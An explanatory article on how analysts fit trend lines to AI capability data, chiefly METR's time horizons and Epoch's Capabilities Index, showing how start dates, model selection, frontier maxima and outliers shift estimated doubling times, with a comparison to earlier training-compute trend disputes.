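# Fitting trends to AI progress data after the fact: start dates, curve shapes and tests for breaks

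## The measurements, the trend line and the analyst's choices

To measure how fast artificial intelligence is improving, researchers usually give each AI model a score, plot the scores against the models' release dates, and fit a line or curve through the points. The slope shows the pace of progress, and extending the line gives a forecast. Much of the recent argument over whether progress is steady, speeding up or levelling off concerns two such series: the time horizons from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI. In both series, an analyst has one or two dozen leading models to work with and usually decides how to fit the curve after seeing the scores.

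A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. If horizons grow exponentially, they take the same number of days to double whatever their current length, and that number is the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January of that year, has three doubling times in a single table, one for each starting year:

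| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The growth column is calculated from the column before it. METR's confidence interval for the fit from 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes both other figures.

Readers of the update have relied on different estimates. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the faster trend since 2024 as confirmed, although it noted that METR's first hint of this trend came from only six data points. The writer Dror Poleg's chart, which uses METR's results file with data to April 2026, lists doubling times of about 188 days for all years and about 129 days since 2023. The gap therefore remained after March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme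 fitted values) used in its measurements.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR bases its measurements on how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the short tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Speeding up a Python program for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours, and a few tasks take longer. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks. METR took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the length of the task, and its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

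An AI model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, separately for each model:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{agent}}\,(\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the human time for the task, and the fit estimates the other two numbers. When the task is as long as $h_{\text{agent}}$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta_{\text{agent}}$, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and $\beta_{\text{agent}} = 1$, the odds of success are $h/t$, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on a third of two-hour tasks and four fifths of fifteen-minute tasks. Real models are close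 to this, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ between about 0.8 and 1.

The 50% is an average across tasks on which a model's success rate varies widely. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

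Estimates of a single model's time horizon are imprecise. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. One of the 2025 paper's main authors later wrote on METR's site that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half, but he still stood by the slope of the long-run trend.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

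METR regresses the logarithm of each horizon on the model's release date $d_i$, using ordinary least squares. That is, it looks for the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ that make

$$\sum_i (\log h_i - a - b\,d_i)^2$$

as small as possible. The logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. The solution for the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)\,\log h_i}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

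where $\bar d$ is the average release date. A model's pull on the slope therefore grows with its distance from that average, so the oldest and newest models count for most.

A horizon doubles when its logarithm rises by $\log 2$, which takes $\log 2 / b$ days. With natural logarithms, a slope of 0.00353 per day gives a doubling time of 196 days. Two models are enough for a rough check of the method. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold rise in 74 months, or 11.7 doublings at about 193 days each. Kwa and colleagues included all their frontier models in the regression and got 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

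If METR had timed every task at half its true length, every horizon would be too short by the same factor, which would change $a$ but not $b$. Many of the errors in the horizons have roughly this form, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Errors that grow with task length can also change $b$. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its 2026 suite. The author writing on METR's site thought this mattered little for the full series, since task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But he reported a colleague's objection that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. That objection applies much more strongly to a fit that covers only recent models than to one that starts in 2019.

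### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers and outside groups score AI models, rather than human timing. Each benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked 38 benchmarks through the models they had in common, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that model $m$ scores $\sigma(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b])$ on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. They estimated all three sets of values together.

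This is close to METR's formula, except that METR measures difficulty by the time a task takes people, while Epoch infers it from the scores. As a result, the ECI has no natural unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching both scales and shrinking $\alpha_b$ to match. Epoch therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and its *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is linear, so analysts report progress in points per year. When the index launched, Epoch estimated that about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch refits everything together as results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone testing it again. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.69 in one edition and 126.19 in a later one. The shift is small next to the later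 edition's interval for that model, 120.78 to 130.06, but two people who fit "the ECI trend" a few months apart may have different numbers for the same models.

### A short series and a high R²

Analysts mostly fit trends to the frontier series, which contains only the models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. Companies release few such models in a year, and METR has to be able to run them. An evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. For the January 2026 update, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some very old ones would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and others had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. Eleven of the 14 were frontier models. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models (their discussion section counts 11). Seven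 of these came from 2024 and 2025, and they had low confidence in a trend fitted to those seven alone.

Their straight line on the logarithmic scale nevertheless fits very well, with an R² of at least 0.96. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the logarithm of a horizon, $\hat y_i$ the line's value on that date, and $\bar y$ the average. The trouble is in the denominator. When a series climbs 3,300-fold, nearly all of its spread around the average is the climb itself, and any line that starts low and ends high will leave small misses by comparison.

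Suppose twelve AI models come out at equal intervals, and their horizons, measured without error, grow at a constant rate for the first half of the series and exactly twice as fast for the second. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons has an R² of 0.97, but its slope is 1.5 times the early rate, which is wrong for both halves. An R² of 0.96 is therefore compatible with steady growth and also with a doubling of the growth rate midway through the period.

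When METR replaced its older estimates with new ones, the doubling time for the full series barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, and R² fell slightly. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, a change that the fit to the full series does not show.

R² can rule out some curve shapes. Kwa and colleagues tried a straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola, and both fitted poorly. They declined to fit curves with more parameters because, with only 12 models and such a good fit from two parameters, a more flexible curve would probably be fitting noise. That is a sound reason not to publish a more flexible curve, but it isn't evidence that the underlying trend is straight on a log scale. Ho and colleagues had the same small-sample problem when they tried to predict METR's horizons. Their combined index reached an R² of 0.85 and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath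 alone reached 0.97, but they suspected the higher figure came from having only about ten models to match.

### Choices made after seeing the data

The term for this latitude, researcher degrees of freedom, comes from psychology. It refers to the defensible choices an analyst can make after seeing the data, any of which may change the result. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly increases the rate of false positives, which are statistically significant findings where no effect exists. According to *Questionable research practices*, a set of university course notes, the three psychologists simulated random data with no effect in them and ran several analyses on each sample, varying the outcome measure, the sample size, the covariates and the experimental conditions they reported. They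 then counted how often at least one analysis came out significant.

An analyst who runs ten analyses and publishes only the best one has obviously gone wrong. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the term "forking paths" for a less obvious problem, in which the analyst runs only one analysis but would have run a different one had the data looked different. Each decision can be reasonable and honest, but the published error bars still account only for the analysis that the analyst ran.

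METR settled on its 2019 start date after exploratory work, which Kwa and colleagues describe openly. They first used only the longer tasks, on which models from before 2023 score essentially zero, and found that time horizons doubled about every six months from 2023 on. With 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such a short series would be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and its successors and extend the series back to 2019. The task authors did not look at how AI models performed while writing them. Extending the series was probably the right decision, and the seven-month doubling time that people quoted throughout 2025 depends on it.

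The same paper refers to its "many somewhat arbitrary choices" and checks them in a long appendix, for example by weighting the tasks differently and adding noise to the human times. The result mostly held. Extending the full trend puts AI that can do month-long software tasks in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extending the trend since 2024 instead gives a 50% chance that it arrives in late 2026 or 2027. Changing the starting year therefore moves the forecast by about the width of that interval.

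Five choices account for most of the disagreement over AI trends:

1. Where the fit starts: with GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-4 in 2023, or the first models of 2024.
2. Which models count: the frontier series alone or every model with a score, and how much weight an uncertain score gets.
3. What units the vertical axis has: minutes on a logarithmic scale, ECI points, or something else. Even minutes depend on the task suite, and METR's has few tasks between about fifteen seconds and four minutes.
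4. What shape the curve has. An exponential trend is straight on a logarithmic scale. A superexponential trend, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, bends upward, and a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling.
5. Whether the trend may break, that is, change its level or slope at some date. An analyst who starts the fit in 2024 has in effect assumed a break there, and has thrown away the earlier points that could have tested the assumption.

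## How the start date sets the doubling time

METR's doubling times from January 2026 (196.5, 130.8 and 88.6 days) come from the same set of horizons, and the fits differ only in their start dates. The start date matters a great deal in a short series, because the slope of a straight line depends most on the points at its two ends. The analyst chooses the first point, while the last is the newest model that anyone has measured.

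### A line through two models

With only two models, the doubling time is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of doublings between their horizons:

$$T = \frac{d_{\text{last}} - d_{\text{first}}}{\log_2\left(h_{\text{last}} / h_{\text{first}}\right)}$$

The doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the starting model. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and METR put its horizon at 320 minutes in the January update. Starting from GPT-4 (14 March 2023, 3.5 minutes), the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025, 60 minutes), it doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days. Starting from o3 (16 April 2025, 121 minutes), it doubled 1.4 times in 222 days, or once every 158 days.

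o3 came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon twice as long. Moving the start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 therefore removes a whole doubling but only 51 days, and the apparent growth falls from about ninefold a year to fivefold. The line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 92 minutes for a model released in late February 2025 and about 116 minutes for one released in mid-April. o3 was close to that line, so starting at o3 gives a similar slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a third below it, so a line starting there is too steep because it includes the catch-up to the trend as well as the trend's own growth.

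Starting at the end of a flat period has the same effect. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, practically the same as the original's. A line from there to Claude Opus 4.5 doubles every 116 days, because it leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely changed and keeps all the growth that followed.

Measurement error also affects the doubling time more when the window is short. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the window starts at GPT-4, the low and high ends of that interval give doubling times of 176 and 128 days. If it starts at o3, they give 453 and 86 days. Both ranges are somewhat too wide, because an unusually easy task suite would raise the horizons of the first and last models together, but the shorter window still gives the wider range.

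### A line through all the models

Nobody at METR draws lines through two points. A regression uses every model in the window, which dampens the influence of the first one without removing it. Suppose $n$ models come out at equal intervals and the first horizon is too low by one doubling, that is, half what the trend would give. The fitted line then gains

$$\frac{6(n-1)}{n(n+1)}$$

extra doublings over the window. With two models this is 1, so the whole error goes into the slope. With six models it is 0.71 and with twelve it is 0.42.

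An error of that size is plausible. One of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote on METR's site that the error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. If the true doubling time is seven months, six models spread over one year should show 1.7 doublings. But if the first model's measured horizon is half its true value, the regression gives 2.4 doublings, or a doubling time of 4.9 months. If the first horizon is twice its true value, the estimate is 12 months. With twelve models spread over six years, halving the first horizon only lowers the estimate from seven months to 6.7.

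The real series behaves much the same way. METR's January update lists new horizons for six models that set records at release: the two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 (214 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares the line through two points with a regression on all the listed models from the same start date. Both columns use METR's horizons and the models' release dates.

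| First model | Horizon | Doubling time, first and last model only | Doubling time, regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 min | 151 days | 137 days (6 models) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.6 min | 116 days | 112 days (5 models) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 min | 113 days | 120 days (4 models) |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 min | 158 days | 158 days (3 models) |

Dropping the original GPT-4 shortens the doubling time by 36 days with the two-point estimate and by 25 days with the regression. Dropping Claude 3.7 Sonnet lengthens it by 45 and 38 days, respectively. So the regression reduces the effect of dropping a model, but not by much when there are only a few models. In the last row it doesn't help at all, because GPT-5 came out almost exactly midway between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and so barely affects the slope.

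### METR's windows since 2025

METR has published doubling times for several windows in successive editions of its work:

| Edition | From 2019 | From 2023 | From 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version of the paper, March 2025 | 212 days | 191 days, without the shortest tasks | 104 days |
| Later version of the paper | 207 days | 172 days, without the shortest tasks | 143 days |
| Original task suite, models to November 2025 | 195.8 days | 165.3 days | 108.9 days |
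| Larger task suite, January 2026 | 196.5 days | 130.8 days | 88.6 days |

The doubling time in the 2019 column differs by 16 days between editions, or about 8%. The difference is 60 days in the 2023 column, and the longest figure in the 2024 column is 1.6 times the shortest. The later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives two figures for 2024. One is 143 days, from a comparison of their tasks with a public coding benchmark, and the other is about three months, from exploratory work that left out the shortest tasks. They described the difference between 207 and 172 days as within the margin of error and left a formal test for a change of slope in 2024 to future work.

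The January 2026 revision changed the 2023 column most, again because of the earliest points in the fit. On the new suite, the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Between the original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the old horizons (5.4 and 289 minutes) give a doubling time of 172 days. Using the new estimate for GPT-4 alone shortens it to 155 days, and using the new estimates for both models shortens it to 151. Most of that reduction therefore comes from a lower estimate for a model from March 2023, not from any new release.

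METR noted that the new doubling time since 2023 falls within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. It added that this is less reassuring than it looks, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the quantity it measures has changed a little. Unlike the old interval, the new one excludes the full-series doubling time. METR published no interval for either fit from 2024.

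Those fits from 2024 begin at the end of a quiet period. On the new suite, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, half a doubling above that of GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. In the 18 months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times, or once every 93 days, which is close to METR's 88.6. Progress may have changed pace for good in 2024, or a lull may have ended and the models caught up with a trend that doubles every five months or so. A fit that starts in 2024 can't distinguish these explanations because it leaves out the lull.

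### Reaching back to GPT-2

Before METR extended its series back to 2019, its exploratory data covered two years and five doublings, with only two models from 2023, and the error bars were very wide. GPT-3 solved none of the original tasks, the shortest of which took people about a minute, and GPT-3.5 solved about 1%. Kwa and colleagues then added shorter tasks, the shortest taking people under two seconds. GPT-2 succeeds on these tasks 40% of the time, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%, so a logistic curve can be fitted to their results.

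For the extension, METR assumed that GPT-2 would fail all of the longer tasks, because it can't hold enough text to run in the software METR uses for them. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. METR hasn't remeasured these three models on its larger suite, so the 196.5-day figure combines old estimates up to 2022 with new ones from 2023 on.

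These few early models strongly affect the slope. Going by the release dates of the 12 frontier models in the paper, GPT-2 alone supplies about 45% of the sum $\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2$ that determines the slope, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 together supply two thirds. On METR's site, the 2025 paper's author granted that the short tasks are of lower quality than some easy public benchmarks, but argued that the slope comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Recalculating the fit with the other 11 models unchanged supports this, since half a second would shorten the 207-day doubling time to about 186 days and three seconds would lengthen it to about 214. This sixfold range in GPT-2's horizon changes the result by less than dropping one model does in a fit to 2025 alone.

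METR also extended the line for 2023 to 2025, fitted without the short tasks, backwards to see whether it would pass near the older models. Kwa and colleagues judged that the two trends agree. This is decent evidence that the short tasks didn't distort the slope, but the error bars were so wide that many lines would have agreed.

### Reasons to start late and reasons to start early

The main argument for a late start date is that AI companies changed how they train models. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the faster growth since 2024 could come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outcomes. Developers now use it to teach models to carry out long sequences of actions. If companies keep training models this way, the data from GPT-2 to GPT-4 reflect a process that no longer drives progress, and the recent slope is a better guide to the next year or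 two.

A METR researcher's post from early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, gives an example of how relying on the long series can mislead a forecaster. When its author made forecasts a month earlier, the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By the time of the post, the author already considered those forecasts "much too conservative".

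But a change in training methods need not change the slope permanently. Kwa and colleagues considered that this kind of training might give only a one-time boost, with growth slowing once companies had exhausted the easy improvements, though they thought a lasting increase in the growth rate more likely. A good fit to recent data doesn't show that faster growth will last, because a trend fitted only to a temporary spurt can also fit well.

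The other argument for an early start is that it gives more data points over a much longer period. The main author who defended the long-run slope on METR's site argued that when horizons span several orders of magnitude, the rate of improvement is clear even if each horizon is imprecise. That holds for a climb from two seconds to several hours, but much less well for a climb from one hour to five.

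In early 2026 some readers took METR's update to mean that horizons now grow tenfold a year, or double every 110 days. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first 2025 model in METR's table, to Claude Opus 4.5 is close to that, at about 9.4-fold a year using only those two models and 8.2-fold with a regression. Starting at o3 instead gives fivefold. The tenfold reading therefore depends largely on the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which METR's interval is 32 to 106 minutes. A horizon of 92 minutes, which is within that interval, would put the model on the line from GPT-4 and make the doubling time measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 150 days.

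The newest measurements can also be unreliable, and this affects late starts most. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A long series can include an unreliable last point, or an unreliable GPT-2 measurement, without much change to the fitted doubling time. The last point has far more influence in a series that starts in 2024 or 2025.

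A forecast can depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, at a doubling time of 218 days, an AI model would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) about 4.8 years after the release of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. Claude Opus 4.5 is about five doublings short of a one-month horizon, and the same calculation starting from it gives July 2028 with the fit from 2019, September 2027 with the fit from 2023, and February 2027 with the fit from 2024.

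Neither an early nor a late start date is right in general. An analyst who starts early assumes that one process has governed the whole period, while one who starts late assumes that a new process has begun and will last. The late start needs more evidence from outside the series, such as a known change in training or spending, because the series has too few points to provide it. An analyst who picks the date because the graph bends there has in effect chosen a low first point.

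### An earlier case: training compute

An earlier dispute of this kind concerned training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that since 2012 the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about tenfold a year. The series ran from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in 2017. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold over the series, whereas Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. The original wording, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month Moore's law, which would have given a twelvefold increase.

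OpenAI's analysts chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and disclosed enough to estimate it, and they aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. An addendum extended the record back to 1959, and the doubling time before 2012 was about two years. The analysts wrote that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that this one would stop in the short term.

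Growth in compute later stopped, or at least slowed sharply. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of over two years for 2018 to 2020. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have needed more than 500 times as much.

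Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, gathered 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, several times as many as anyone before them, and divided the record into eras. Their main results stand beside the earlier ones here:

| Analysis | Period | Models | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | 7 added to OpenAI's | over 2 years |
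| Sevilla and colleagues, before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

The start date hardly mattered for the deep-learning era. With all models included, the doubling time is 5.6 months for a 2010 start and 5.7 months for a 2012 start. The later start drops only seven of 98 systems and leaves ten years of data. METR's fits have less data, so the start date can affect them more.

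The estimated doubling time depended on which models Sevilla and colleagues set aside. They separated out a group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, because they thought big corporate budgets had started a separate trend. They picked the group by eye from the graph, then chose a threshold that would select it, 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models from around the same date. They dropped five systems with unusually low compute in the same way. They report all this openly, including their lack of confidence in the line between large-scale and regular-scale models. A single fit to all 79 models from 2016 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, while separate fits give 5.9 months for the regular models and 10.7 for the large ones. Sevilla and colleagues allowed that the apparent slowdown among the large models might be noise, and they found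 no slowdown after 2015 when they looked only at models that set a compute record.

Sevilla and colleagues blamed the gap between OpenAI's figure and Lyzhov's on small samples and on the assumption of a single trend. The choice of dates also explains much of it. For September 2012 to December 2017, almost the same years as OpenAI's series, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models, so OpenAI's figure was about right for its window. But AlphaGo Zero was far larger than other systems of its time. It steepened OpenAI's trend because it came near the end of the series, and Lyzhov measured GPT-3 against it, which made growth in the following years look close to zero.

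Later data fit a rate close to the long-run one. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the compute used to train the most impressive language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, which implies a doubling time of five and a half months or less. This figure also depends on its starting point, because GPT-2 used much less training compute than AlphaGo Zero, but it is close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2010 to 2022 and far from both 3.4 months and two years.

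A longer series does not always give a better forecast. An analyst in 2018 who used every system since 1959 would have mixed in half a century of two-year doublings and predicted far too little growth. Starting in 2012 was a good decision, because deep learning had changed how much compute researchers used. The error in OpenAI's estimate came from the end of the series, where a few recent systems were exceptional and nobody could yet know it.

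## Which models are counted and how errors are handled

One exceptional system, AlphaGo Zero, distorted OpenAI's compute trend. A frontier series favours exceptional results by design, because only record scores get in.

### The frontier as a running maximum

Let $y_j$ be the measured score of model $j$ (for METR, the logarithm of its time horizon) and $d_j$ its release date. The frontier at date $t$ is

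$$M(t) = \max_{j:\, d_j \le t} y_j$$

and a model adds a point to the series only if it raises $M$. The series therefore can't fall. If a record turns out to rest on a fluke, the curve stays where it was until someone measures the record holder again.

Each $y_j$ is a true score plus an error, and when several models are about equally good, the one with the largest upward error sets the record. METR's typical error bars, a factor of two in each direction, correspond to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The measured horizon of the highest-scoring of three equally capable models would then exceed its true horizon by 35% on average, and that of the highest-scoring of five by about 50%. Both figures are upper estimates, because part of the error is common to all models and doesn't affect which one scores highest.

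A constant overshoot raises the whole line but doesn't change its slope, while an increase in the number of contenders makes the slope steeper. Suppose the true doubling time was seven months throughout, but each record in 2023 had one contender and each record in 2025 had five. The true horizon doubles 3.4 times in two years. The extra contenders add about 0.6 of a doubling by luck, so the measured doubling time is six months.

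When measurement error makes a record score too high, later models have to beat it, so real improvements go unrecorded for a while. Whether a model is counted therefore depends on errors in earlier measurements, which violates the assumption of independent points in the textbook formula for the uncertainty of a slope.

Some models set records by small margins. On METR's original task suite, xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes and Claude Opus 4.1 had 114, and both beat o3, which had 94. On the January 2026 suite, o3's horizon rose to 121 minutes, so neither newer model would count as a record unless its own figure also rose. A frontier series includes a model only if it beats the previous best, although the author who defended the slope on METR's site wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best.

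Any trend fitted to METR's data depends first on which models METR chooses to measure. METR warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models, and a copy from August 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, argued that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier. METR also publishes only estimates it considers reliable. As it runs short of tasks long enough to test the strongest models, the estimates it withholds will mostly be for those models.

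### Epoch's four versions of the data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each data series in four ways to check whether its conclusions depended on the method of preparation.

| Version | What it contains | What it corrects | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records at release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Nothing (Epoch's and METR's usual method) | Lucky errors; uneven spacing |
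| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Selection by score | Judgement about which names count; other developers left out |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Extra weight for periods with many releases | Lucky errors; long flat steps |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between consecutive records, read off daily | Apparent speed-up from more frequent releases | Lucky errors; scores that no model had yet reached |

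Of these options, only counting named releases allows the series to go down, because a disappointing flagship stays in. It also excludes minor variants that score well by luck. However, it lets companies' marketing departments influence the data, since they decide which models get a new number.

The two daily versions differ in how they treat the time between records. A daily maximum stays flat until the next record, so it lags behind steady progress by half the gap between records on average. If records go from one every eight months to one every two, the average lag shrinks from four months of progress to one. The daily maximum therefore gains three extra months of progress during the change, although the underlying pace is the same. Interpolation removes this effect but uses the next record before it existed, which is reasonable for describing the past and awkward for judging a forecast.

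Daily values also make a small dataset look large. A dozen records spread over three years become more than a thousand rows with no new information. To test whether its results were stable, Epoch dropped single models from the release-based versions and blocks of 10% of the days from the daily versions, because removing one day would have changed almost nothing. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

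### A trend through the models named "gpt"

A figure in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's data for 2019 to 2025, using the horizon at an 80% success rate. It fits an exponential to the 10 of METR's 32 models whose names contain "gpt", regardless of whether they were at the frontier. This leaves out every Claude, Gemini and Grok model, and also OpenAI's own o1 and o3, which were among the strongest models of their time.

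The slope changed little, with a fitted doubling time of about seven months, close to the 204 days that Kwa and colleagues found for the 80% horizon with all their frontier models. The choice of models also makes little difference for the newer 50% horizons. A regression on the two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gives a doubling time of about 141 days, and adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 shortens it to about 133.

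This was partly luck, because GPT-5 set a record when it came out in August 2025. A month earlier, the same rule would have left GPT-4o, at about five minutes, among the latest points, even though o3 had already reached 121 minutes. The figure would have shown progress nearly stalled. The paper also extrapolates to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", so the choice of models matters more than it would in a description of past progress.

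### Outliers and filled-in values

METR assumed GPT-2 would fail all the longer tasks and scored it zero on them. Kwa and colleagues thought this reasonable because the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero, and removing the filled-in values had a negligible effect. A small effect is expected, since a logistic curve with a two-second horizon and a typical slope would already predict that GPT-2 succeeds on only about 3% of one-minute tasks and 0.3% of ten-minute tasks. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of a correct guess, and METR didn't correct for guessing. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the results.

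Points far from the line are harder to deal with. In the 2025 paper, o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that chance alone would put a model that far out about 0.6% of the time. That is strong evidence if the analyst had planned in advance to test the newest model. But if the analyst would have remarked on any of the 12 frontier models that stood out, the chance of at least one such result is about 7%. Kwa and colleagues took o3's position as a sign that growth may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. Someone who dropped o3 as an outlier would have assumed that growth had not sped up, and the trend would have looked steadier than the data were.

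Distance from the trend line is a poor reason to drop a data point. A defensible reason is a problem with the measurement, such as a broken test environment or a model that was no longer available in its original form, and it must apply equally to models on either side of the line. Even then, readers need to see the fit with and without the point.

METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours looks like a reason of this kind, but following it removes only high values. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, and that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least 16 hours". Leaving Mythos out lowers the recent slope, and so does entering it as exactly 16 hours if the true value is higher. Statisticians call such a value censored, and some methods can use it as a lower bound, though ordinary least squares can't.

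### What the error bars cover

METR calculates its intervals with a three-level bootstrap, which simulates repeating the measurement by drawing new samples from the data already collected. It draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. It then refits the logistic curve to each sample, using 10,000 samples in the 2025 paper. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

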